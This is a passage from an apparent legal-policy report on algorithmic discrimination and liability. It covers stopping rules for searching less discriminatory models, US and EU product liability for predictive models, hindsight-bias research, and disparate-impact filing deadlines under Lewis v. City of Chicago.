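A firm's argument that any search is hopeless because accuracy and equality conflict holds only for extremely accurate models. Suppose 650 of 1,000 men and 610 of 1,000 women would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve only those people, leaving a gap of 4 points between men and women. Refusing 40 of the men who would repay would remove the gap, and the model would still be right about 1,960 of the 2,000 people, or 98%. The lender's models are right about 85%, so in theory there is a lot of room for improvement. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they warn that such a model may exist without anyone being able to find it.

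Finding a less discriminatory rule can take too much computation. If a lender sorts applicants into 40 types and decides whether to approve each type, it has 2⁴⁰ possible rules, or about 1.1 trillion. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rule has a smaller disparity than the firm's, while being at least as useful to the firm, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof shows that a fast method could also solve the well-known puzzle of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given total.

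Finding a model with close to the smallest possible disparity is much easier than finding the single best one. Laufer and colleagues describe an efficient method that comes as near to that minimum as the firm chooses. If the law ignored very small improvements, a firm could not use the difficulty of finding the best model as a defence.

Both results assume that the firm knows, for every type of applicant, what share will repay and how common that type is in each group. This assumption makes the first result stronger, because a problem that is hard with perfect knowledge is at least as hard without it. But it limits the second, since a real lender has only a sample of past records. Laufer and colleagues say that their proof does not show that a firm can learn a nearly optimal model from such a sample, although other researchers have developed methods for doing this with several types of model.

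They also suggest that if a claimant finds a significantly better model, a court might infer that the firm did not search thoroughly. That inference is sound only if the improvement was visible in data the firm had or should have obtained. The mortgage lender, for example, could have searched its 2,000 test records perfectly and still not have seen h2's advantage.

### A rule for when to stop

Hays and colleagues answer Pace's question by comparing the cost of one more model with what the firm can expect to gain from it. The firm proceeds in five steps:

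1. It chooses a training procedure with some randomness in it, and discards any model that is not accurate enough to use.
2. It sets the cost of training one more model, c, and the value of reducing the disparity by one point, b.
3. It divides c by b. The result is the threshold, the smallest expected improvement worth paying for.
4. After each new model, it calculates an upper limit on how much the next one can be expected to improve on the best so far.
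5. It stops when that limit falls below the threshold.

The expected improvement is the chance that the next model will be better, multiplied by the average improvement if it is. The firm knows neither number, but it can limit both. A model cannot improve on a gap of 6 points by more than 6 points. After t models, where t is at least 2, the chance that the next one will beat them all is, with 95% confidence, no more than

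1 − ((t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

After 100 models, the upper limit on the chance that the next one will be the best so far is 7.4%. The average chance is only about 1%, because the newest of 101 models is no more likely to be the best than any other, but the limit allows for the possibility that the first 100 were unusually poor by chance. The limit holds at every stage of the search at once, so the firm can check its results after each model without weakening the guarantee.

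Suppose the mortgage lender spends $1,000 to train and check each model and values a one-point reduction at $10,000. Its threshold is 0.1 points.

| Models trained | Smallest gap so far | Highest likely chance that the next is better | Limit on expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 points | 95% | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 7.0 points | 44% | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 6.2 points | 7.4% | 0.46 points |
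| 556 | 6.0 points | 1.7% | just under 0.1 points |

The lender can stop after 556 models. It then has what Hays and colleagues call a certificate, evidence for a court that training another model in the same way was not worth the cost. The first row shows that the lender's actual search, which tested only h1 and h2, gave it almost no basis for saying that a third model would not be much better.

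To get the certificate, the lender has spent $556,000, although it values removing the whole 6-point gap at only $60,000. With other figures, too, the formula requires a firm to spend several times what the remaining gap is worth to it once the search goes beyond a handful of models. A lender might still pay, because the certificate could help it defend a lawsuit. If the lender can make the stronger assumption that models with smaller gaps are no more common than those with larger ones, the limit on the average improvement is halved, and it can stop after 253 models.

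In practice, the gains usually run out much sooner. Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of public records: the Adult income data, a 2018 survey of employment in Alabama, and 2017 mortgage applications in New York. They trained three common types of model on each and measured the disparity between white people and everyone else. They treated each full dataset as the whole population, so they could calculate the true expected gain as well as the limit.

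In every case, the true gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than it would have with perfect knowledge. It took longer with logistic regression and with the mortgage data.

Training each model on these small samples cost about $0.00004. A large lender's models would cost more to train and would probably differ less from one another, so a court could not apply the figure of 60 as a standard for every firm.

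The guarantee did not always hold when the researchers measured disparities on limited test data, as a real firm must. The true gain should have exceeded the limit in no more than 5% of searches, but on the employment data it exceeded it in 38% with random forests and in 16% and 20% with the other two types of model. On the mortgage data it never exceeded the limit. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to the artificial way they built the experiment and expect the rule to work better in practice. Until someone confirms this, a court should treat the certificate as useful evidence of effort rather than as a guarantee with a known error rate.

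### What the certificate does not cover

The rule depends on b, which the firm chooses and Hays and colleagues take as given. In the example, one point means 100 more approvals for every 10,000 women who apply, so a lender that values a point at $10,000 values each additional approval at $100. If it valued each one at $1,000, it would need to train about 7,100 models instead of 556.

A court could detect a low valuation from the number of models the lender tried. If the lender had stopped after 100 models and claimed to have followed the rule, it must have valued a point at no more than about $2,200, or $22 per approval. The parties could then argue about whether that value was reasonable, which is more useful than arguing about whether 100 models is a large number.

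The certificate also assumes that the firm's records come from the same population the model will be used on. If the lender moves into another state or interest rates change, a search on the old records may no longer be informative. The rule would not have revealed h2's later advantage if the applicants had changed.

The guarantee also doesn't cover models that the firm could have built in another way, because it applies to one training procedure, which the firm must fix in advance. The lender's 556 models might all use the same inputs and the same definition of default. Black and colleagues suggest comparing models that define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. They also describe research on the US tax authority, which found that audits shifted away from Black and lower-income taxpayers when models predicted how much tax people had failed to report, rather than whether they had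 failed to report any. Retraining with the original target, however many times, would not have tested that change. The same is true of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

Hays and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that a firm use the rule to decide when to move on to another part of the process. They add that a regulator might criticise a firm for training a million models when 100 would have achieved nearly the same result. Training many models can therefore be a sign of poor searching if they are all minor variations on one design.

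Finally, the certificate bounds only the average gain from one more attempt. A much better model may still exist, and a claimant who trains another 10,000 models may find it.

### What an outsider can find

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than human decision-makers. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone and gives the same output for the same input, so a claimant can test the firm's justification and propose a specific alternative. A rejected loan applicant could not rerun a loan officer's judgement on 20,000 old applications, but she could rerun a model on them, provided she has access to it.

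*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes estimating whether a better model exists, which takes fewer resources than building one. For any level of disparity, there is a limit to how well a model of a given size can predict. If the firm's model falls well short of that limit, a better one should be possible.

The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve to their results, and uses a formula to estimate the limit for a model as large as the firm's. She needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The firm would have to supply all of this except perhaps the test data, but it could keep the model secret.

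The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, and the formula covers one measure of accuracy and one of disparity. The method also produces an estimate instead of a model. After *Allen*, where the officers lost because they could not show how their proposal would work, a claimant would be unwise to rely on the estimate alone. It would be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge to order the firm to hand over its model, or to challenge a firm's claim that its search was thorough. A firm could use the same method before deployment to check, with little effort, whether a longer search was worthwhile.

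### Whether the records count against the firm

A thorough search leaves a record of every model the firm rejected. Under the rule that Scherer and colleagues propose, that record is almost the only evidence that could make the firm liable for past decisions, so the safest way to avoid liability would be to train one model and measure nothing. Scherer and colleagues would allow a disparate treatment claim against an employer that avoided searching because it wanted to discriminate, but few claimants could prove that motive.

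Laufer and colleagues found that good searches often pass over the model that later proves least discriminatory. This weakens the proposal by Scherer and colleagues less than it seems to, because they would also require the claimant to show that rejecting the model was objectively unreasonable.

A duty to search would reverse the incentive to keep no records. Black and colleagues would find that a firm had failed in this duty if it could not explain its search, so a missing record would hurt the firm more than one showing that it had rejected other models for sensible reasons. A useful record, written at the time, would include each model's accuracy and disparity, the data behind those figures, and the reason for the choice. It should also state in advance how much accuracy the firm would give up to reduce disparity, since Upstart and its monitor never agreed on that.

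A record of the search would be dangerous for a firm that had rejected a clearly fairer model without good reason, but that firm could not say the harm was unforeseen.

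## Later knowledge in product liability, and hindsight bias

A firm that searched carefully for dangers before deployment will ask a court to judge it by what it could have known at the time. Courts do this in negligence cases, because liability for negligence depends on whether the defendant acted reasonably. Product liability law can make a company pay for harm from a dangerous product without proof of carelessness, and courts have disagreed about whether this includes dangers that nobody could have discovered when the company sold the product.

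### Knowledge at the time of the act

The best-known English case on the date of knowledge is the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men had minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital on 13 October 1947, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital's anaesthetists kept in phenol, a disinfectant, so that germs on the glass could not reach the needle. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

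The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine was dangerous and had checked each ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that a crack could be invisible. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to that danger in 1951. Some hospitals dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have exposed the leak, but Graham had never heard of this precaution. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the Court of Appeal found no negligence.

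In the Hand formula, the burden of precaution (B) was almost zero, since Graham needed only to ask a nurse to add dye. But a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would also have put the risk of an invisible crack at about zero, and so would have seen no reason to add it. A hospital that kept using undyed phenol after 1951 would have had a much weaker defence, just as hospitals had less excuse for trusting Epic's sepsis model after the critical study of 2021.

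### Treating the maker as if it had known

US law recognises three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design and an inadequate warning. A maker is liable for a manufacturing flaw, such as a loose wire in one pacemaker, however careful it was. The dispute about later knowledge concerns the other two kinds, where the product is made as intended. A fault in a predictive model would normally be one of these, since every copy of the model is the same.

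The New Jersey Supreme Court took the strictest view in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). The claimants were workers who said asbestos products had given them cancer and other illnesses, and the families of workers who had died. Some had worked with asbestos since the 1930s. The makers argued in their defence that until the 1960s, US doctors had not recognised the danger to people who handled asbestos insulation. The claimants disputed this, but the court assumed it was true and still rejected the defence. It treated the makers as if they had known of the danger and asked only whether a product without a warning was reasonably safe.

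The New Jersey Supreme Court wanted the price of a product to include the cost of the injuries it causes. The manufacturers replied that nobody can include the cost of an unpredicted danger in a price, so the public would pay through higher insurance premiums generally. The court saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost among the public to leaving it with the people who had fallen ill.

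The court also expected liability to encourage safety research. What scientists can discover in a given year depends partly on how much an industry has already spent on research, and the court thought it unfair to excuse a maker that had spent too little. Finally, it doubted that juries could decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier, because each side would have to call experts in the history of science to speculate about tests that nobody had run.

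### The return to knowledge at the date of sale

The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, said that he had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and the end of 1963, when she was a small child. Her teeth turned grey. Lederle, the drug's maker, said that nobody had known of this side effect when it sold the drug.

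The court held that a maker must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it distributed the product. It reasoned that people learn nothing from a warning of an unknowable danger. The court did not overrule *Beshada* but confined it to its own circumstances. Both decisions were unanimous, and three judges took part in both. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), a federal court held that asbestos makers in New Jersey still could not use the defence that a danger was unknowable, even if other makers could.

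The rule in *Feldman* is still demanding. The maker must know what an expert in its field would know, keep up with research and take account of complaints from users. It must also prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available, whereas in negligence the claimant must prove that the defendant should have known about it.

The date at which a manufacturer's knowledge is judged also moves forward with each sale. Researchers had reported from 1956 that related drugs built up in animals' teeth and bones, and the experts disagreed about what Lederle should have concluded from this by 1960. But on 16 November 1962, Lederle proposed a warning about stained teeth for all its drugs of this type. It went on selling Declomycin without the warning until December 1963, partly because the federal drug regulator saw too little evidence about that drug. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered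 a new trial because the trial judge had considered only what Lederle knew in 1960. If Feldman had taken Declomycin, Lederle would be liable at least for making the damage worse after it knew of the risk.

Under this rule, a developer that sells a triage score to one hospital in January and to another in June has to meet the standard of knowledge on the date of each sale. If hospitals subscribe to the score, a claimant might argue that every renewal is a new sale, though this would extend *Feldman* beyond its facts.

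The American Law Institute took a similar position in 1998, when its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability limited design and warning claims to "foreseeable risks of harm". In its commentary, the Institute accepted that liability for unforeseeable risks might increase spending on safety, but argued that such spending would be guesswork and that makers should face a standard they can meet. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about breast implants, the highest court in Massachusetts abandoned a rule like *Beshada*'s and limited the duty to warn to risks that were reasonably foreseeable or discoverable at the time of sale.

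Insurance gives some support to the narrower rule. Lior notes that insurers such as Munich Re already cover AI risks, and expects them to set more accurate premiums as they collect data. That should work for a known error rate but less well for an undiscovered danger, because insurers have no past claims from which to set a premium, and a single fault in a widely used model could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

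*Beshada*'s argument that liability encourages research is also weaker than it first appears. Under *Feldman*, a developer is already liable for faults that reasonable testing would have found. *Beshada* adds liability for faults that no available test could have found, which gives a developer no guidance on what to test. That liability might still lead an industry to develop better tests. It also gives developers less reason to stay ignorant, because ignorance is no longer a defence.

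### When a US court treats a model as a product

A patient can use these rules only if the court treats the model as a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software does not fit this definition neatly.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a product liability claim over the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that helps New Jersey judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. June Rodgers had sued the foundation behind the score, alleging that a man released with the help of the score murdered her son days later. The court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute, because the foundation did not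 distribute it commercially and it was neither tangible property nor sufficiently similar to it. The decision is not binding precedent.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was more favourable to the claimant. A mother blamed a chatbot app for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered the point. Ramakrishnan lists the case among the first major group of tort suits over foundation models. Chatbot suits like this one give little direct guidance on liability for a model that ranks patients or borrowers.

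A commercial triage score has features of both cases. Its developer sells it, unlike the New Jersey risk score, and a complaint that it treats blanks as normal concerns its design. But the developer could argue that the score is only information for a doctor to consider. The patient has a reasonable product liability case against the developer but a poor one against the hospital, because courts usually treat medical care as a service. In *Feldman*, the court contrasted drug makers with doctors and dentists for this reason.

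Product liability fits the mortgage lender even less well, because the lender uses h1 itself and does not sell it, and the rejected applicant has suffered only financial loss.

### What the EU directive covers

The EU has answered the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law, because the old one covers only earlier products. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

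The European Parliament and Council (2024) say in the directive's preamble, which helps courts interpret its articles, that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or customers use it over the internet. They treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A firm that makes a product for its own use can also be its manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own triage score may be liable for it, even if the hospital is publicly funded.

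The European Parliament and Council limit compensation to individuals who suffer one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive's preamble excludes claims for discrimination alone, as well as for pure economic loss and breaches of privacy. A woman refused a mortgage on the basis of h1 would have to claim under equality law instead. But if a triage score underestimated how ill women were, and a woman died as a result, her family could claim for her death under the directive. The disparity between women and men might help to prove that the score was defective.

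### What makes a model defective in the EU

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that the model learned the dangerous behaviour after release.

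A court also has to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. This could help a patient whose infection a sepsis model missed. But one missed case would not necessarily prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect model.

A better product, including a later update, does not by itself make the earlier one defective. If a developer replaces its triage score with a more accurate version, an injured patient has to show that the old version was less safe than people were entitled to expect, not only that the new version would have given the right answer.

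Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. According to the European Parliament and Council, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show such difficulty.

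### The development risk defence

A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development risk defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, so a small developer cannot rely on its own lack of expertise. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the 1985 version of the defence referred to the most advanced knowledge, provided that this knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser said that a European manufacturer might not be expected to find, for example, research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

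The defence would not help much if a triage score misread blank entries. Even if nobody had thought of the problem, a developer could have discovered it by entering one record with a missing value.

In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but had no test to identify which bags. The judge rejected the development risks defence because the risk itself was known. By that reasoning, the defence would not protect a developer that knows its model misses 1% of emergencies but cannot tell which ones. The developer would have to argue instead that a model with that error rate is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

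Countries can remove the defence. Under the 1985 law, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Under the new directive, countries can keep these exceptions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exception has to cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A country could try to remove the defence for medical AI, for example. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, so whether the defence is available can depend on where a claimant sues.

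The new directive does not bind the UK, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 still contains the older defence. It is less clear whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical product.

### When the developer can still update the model

The directive changes the date of knowledge most for products that stay within the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The development risk defence then depends on the state of knowledge when the product was launched "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

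Suppose a developer releases a triage score in January 2027. The score gives low priority to patients with a rare inherited condition that keeps their blood pressure normal during severe bleeding. Doctors first describe the condition in March 2028, and nobody could have discovered the problem before then. One patient with the condition dies in February 2028 and another in June. The developer could have updated the score in April but did not.

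| Rule | Death in February 2028 | Death in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in releasing the score | Not liable | Not liable for the release |
| *Beshada*, if a court extended it to the score | Possibly liable | Possibly liable |
| *Feldman* | Not liable | Not liable for a sale made before March |
| EU directive | Has a defence, unless national law removes it | Defence probably fails |

The word "or" leaves some doubt about the last result, because the developer might argue that it need only show that the defect was undiscoverable in January 2027. A court would probably require proof that the defect stayed undiscoverable while the developer could still correct it, since the reference to the period of control would otherwise add almost nothing.

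A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after launch. The European Parliament and Council remove that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A developer therefore can't avoid liability merely because its own careless update introduced the fault after launch.

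Updates can also extend the period for bringing a claim. Most claims expire ten years after a product's launch, but a substantial modification starts a new period. The European Parliament and Council say that an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. Where product safety law does not define "substantial modification", a change qualifies only if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its first risk assessment.

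### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have given people suing under national fault-based rules access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It could have helped people with claims outside product liability, including some rejected applicants. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

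Some politicians want the withdrawn proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members said the EU needed less regulation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

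### Experiments on hindsight

A judge or juror deciding what someone could have discovered has to imagine not knowing what happened next. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, makes this difficult.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then used the facts in it to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred.

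| Outcome | Average estimate by people told no outcome | Average estimate by people told that this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People who believed that an outcome had happened thought it more likely than others did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still gave it too high a probability.

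Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied the idea to negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In their scenario, debris could collect against a city's drawbridge during the winter and cause a flood, and the city could pay someone to watch the bridge. One group of participants imagined a hearing before the winter and decided whether the city should take this precaution. Another imagined a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Both groups received equivalent evidence about the risk.

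In the first group, which had not heard about the flood, 24% thought that the city should take the precaution. In the second group, which had heard about it, 57% found the city negligent. A third group also heard about the flood, but received an instruction designed to counter hindsight bias. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the second group.

Later research confirms the basic effect but suggests it is smaller. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and again found hindsight bias. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If 35% of people would have called an event foreseeable before it happened, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 50% afterward. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham (1991) reviewed 122 studies and considered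 the average effect small. An effect of either size could still matter in a close case.

Judges show hindsight bias too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a case to 167 US federal magistrate judges and told each one of three possible results on appeal. The judges were much more likely to say they would have predicted the result they had been told. But in a 2011 study by the same researchers, judges who knew what a police search had found and judges who didn't made similar decisions about whether the police had good reason to search. Detailed legal rules may have helped them, so the bias probably affects some kinds of ruling more than others.

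Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked neuropsychologists to judge a diagnosis after learning the answer, and found less bias among those who first had to write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. But asking for too many reasons can increase the bias. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) found that people who struggled to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely.

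The surest protection against hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from the person who judges the earlier decision, although a court often cannot do this. Another is to choose a legal rule that does not depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. In *Beshada*, the court did not consider what the asbestos makers should have known, so hindsight bias about that question could not have affected its ruling.

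### A judge looking at a chart of disparities

None of these experiments tested judges with a chart of disparities, so applying their results to the mortgage lender is an inference. Suppose a judge sees a chart on which h1 and h2 both start with a gap of 8 points, then h1's gap rises to 9 and h2's falls to 7. The judge will probably overestimate how easily the lender could have predicted these changes.

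That error could matter when the judge decides whether the lender should have chosen h2 or searched for longer. It would not matter to whether h1 caused a disparity, because the lender's foresight is irrelevant to that decision. That decision requires h1's later results but not h2's, so the court could hold back h2's later results until it has decided whether the lender's search was adequate.

The court could also give a neutral expert only the records the lender had before deployment, and ask which model the expert would have chosen and what further tests a careful lender would have run. If the expert saw no reason to prefer h2, the lender's claim that it could not have known would be more convincing. If the expert immediately asked for a larger test, and the lender had the records to run one, the lender could not dismiss the criticism as hindsight.

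A chart that showed the range of differences consistent with the lender's test beside the later results might also help, by reminding the judge that h2 could have turned out worse. The two models tied in that test, but the difference between them had a standard error of about 2 points, so h2's gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 points smaller than h1's to 4 points larger.

Hindsight can also favour the firm. If h1's gap had fallen to 1 point in use, a judge might think the lender had tested h1 well enough, even if the lender had hardly tested it.

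## What the firm owes once it has the later data

A judge who blames the mortgage lender for launching h1 may be relying on hindsight. But a year later the lender has a year of applications on which to compare the two models, so a judge can blame it for still using h1 without relying on hindsight. Each month the lender decides again, if only by default, to keep h1, and what it can reasonably foresee changes with the evidence.

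### How the lender's excuse runs out

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, and the lender reruns h2 on every application. Suppose also that every monthly report shows a gap of 9 percentage points for h1 and 7 for h2. The more people apply, the harder it becomes to explain the 2-point difference as chance.

| Time | Stage | Standard error of the difference | h2's advantage, in standard errors | Extra women h2 would have approved so far |
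|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The models have tied in testing | 2.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| End of month 1 | First report | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 20 |
| End of month 4 | Early warning | 1.0 point | 2.0 | 80 |
| End of month 8 | Confirmed advantage | 0.7 points | 2.8 | 160 |
| End of month 12 | Continued use of h1 | 0.6 points | 3.5 | 240 |

The first report is already enough to confirm that h1 approves fewer women than men, since a gap of 9 points is about four standard errors even with one month of data, so the lender has to be ready to justify h1 from the start. But the report provides little evidence about h2, because chance alone would produce a difference of 2 points or more between equal models about a third of the time. A careful lender would therefore keep collecting data.

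By month 4 the difference reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. A lender that checks every month still has reason for caution, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. Over ten monthly checks, two equally good models would cross that threshold at least once about 19% of the time. Requiring about 2.6 standard errors at each check brings the risk back to roughly 5%, and h2 meets that stricter threshold in month 7.

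After month 8, the lender needs some time to approve h2 and put it into service. A month may be enough because the lender has already built the model, whereas Chicago in *Adams* had to design a promotion process from scratch. From month 10, the lender's best remaining argument is that it doesn't know whether applicants that only h2 approves would repay. But the two models tied on accuracy in testing, and the lender could learn more by using h2 for a random half of new applicants. The argument gets weaker the longer the lender declines to do so.

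Of the 240 women in the last row, 180 applied in the first nine months and 60 in the last three. The lender can tell most of the 180, but not the 60, that it had no good reason to prefer h2 when it refused them.

### Each use of a test can start a new claim

In employment law, the date of a decision also determines whether anyone can still challenge it. A worker must normally file a charge with the EEOC within 300 days of the unlawful practice, or 180 days in a few states. If that period began when an employer launched its model, it could expire before anyone noticed a disparity.

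The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010). In July 1995, Chicago gave a written test to more than 26,000 firefighter applicants. The following January, it announced that it would draw names at random from those who had scored 89 or more out of 100. It told applicants who had scored from 65 to 88 that they had passed but would probably not hear from it again. Chicago drew its first group in May 1996 and ten more over the next six years.

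A Black applicant from the middle band filed the first charge on 31 March 1997, which was 430 days after the announcement and 319 days after the first draw. Chicago conceded that the cutoff had a severe disparate impact on Black applicants. The trial judge found that the city had not justified it, and ordered Chicago to hire 132 members of the class and divide back pay among the others. The Seventh Circuit reversed because the charge was late. In its view, the city had discriminated only once, when it sorted the scores, and the hiring had followed automatically.

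The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "uses" a practice that causes a disparate impact, and Chicago had used the cutoff every time it drew another group. The missed deadline barred a challenge to the decision to adopt the cutoff, but not to the later draws. A claim of intentional discrimination, by contrast, requires a deliberate act of discrimination within the filing period.

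Chicago had warned that employers would face claims over practices they had used for years, after witnesses had forgotten the reasons for them. The Supreme Court accepted this but thought the city's reading would also have odd results. An employer that was not challenged promptly could have kept using an unlawful test forever. Applicants would also have had a reason to file charges as soon as an employer announced a practice, before they had any basis for expecting a disparity. This second problem would be especially serious for predictive models, because their disparities may appear only once they are in use.

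When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2011), in *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, limited the ruling. The court removed all relief for the May 1996 group because the charge had come too late for that draw. It also required proof of a disparate impact in each draw the claimants challenged. They could prove this without analysing each draw separately, because Chicago had chosen at random from the same pool each time and had never suggested that any group was unusual.

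If Chicago had hired in order of score, each group would have needed its own analysis, and some might have shown no disparity. Easterbrook added that a city might be able to justify hiring people who scored 100 ahead of those who scored 85, even if it could not justify preferring a 90 to an 88. In *Chin v. Port Authority* (2012), the Second Circuit similarly held that alleging a continuing practice did not allow police officers to recover for promotions they missed outside the filing period.

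If an employer uses h1 to score applicants as they arrive, each rejection is a new use of the model, and the launch date hardly matters. *Lewis* matters more for an employer that scores everyone once and fills vacancies from the stored list for years. In either case, a charge filed in month 24 would cover about the previous ten months, back to month 14. If the employer's reports had confirmed h2's advantage by month 8, the employer would have had that evidence before every decision in that period.

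Testing each day's decisions separately would make little sense. With about 33 men and 33 women applying each day, the gap between their selection rates has a standard error of 12 points, so one day's figures prove almost nothing. Over a month, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. The reasoning on remand supports combining the days as long as the model and the applicants stay much the same. An employer that retrains its model every week, or keeps moving the cutoff, could argue that each version needs its own proof. If a court accepted this argument without question, employers could avoid liability by making frequent small updates.

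The Seventh Circuit wrote that what matters is whether the employer has adequately justified a test's "application". This suggests that a justification can expire. If an employer showed when it introduced the test that high scorers did better work, but later records show that they don't, the old study is a poor defence of new rejections. Neither *Lewis* opinion had to decide whether a justification can expire, because the trial judge had found the cutoff unjustified from the beginning.

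A mortgage applicant needs *Lewis* less, because the Fair Housing Act normally gives her two years to sue from the date the lender refused her, however long the lender has been using h1.

### Warnings, recalls and updates after a sale

A hospital that uses a triage score makes a new decision about every patient, so ordinary negligence law covers what it learns while using the score. Once a nurse reports that the model treats blank readings as normal, the hospital has to reconsider its precautions before the next patient arrives. If the developer was careful when it sold the score, a patient injured later has to show that the developer owed a duty after the sale.

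The 1998 Restatement on product liability recognises a duty to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would give a warning. It lists four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

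A developer of hospital software will usually meet all four once it knows about the blank readings. Suppose 200 hospitals use its score, and each has a 1% chance per year of an injury worth $4 million from this fault. The expected harm is

200 × 0.01 × $4,000,000 = $8 million a year.

The developer has a list of its customers and could send them a warning for a few thousand dollars. The injured patient would still have to prove that the hospital would have acted on the warning.

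Not every state accepts this duty. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court declined to require manufacturers to warn about dangers they first discover after a product has left their control. A developer that computes the score on its own servers would have trouble using that reasoning, since the product has never left its control.

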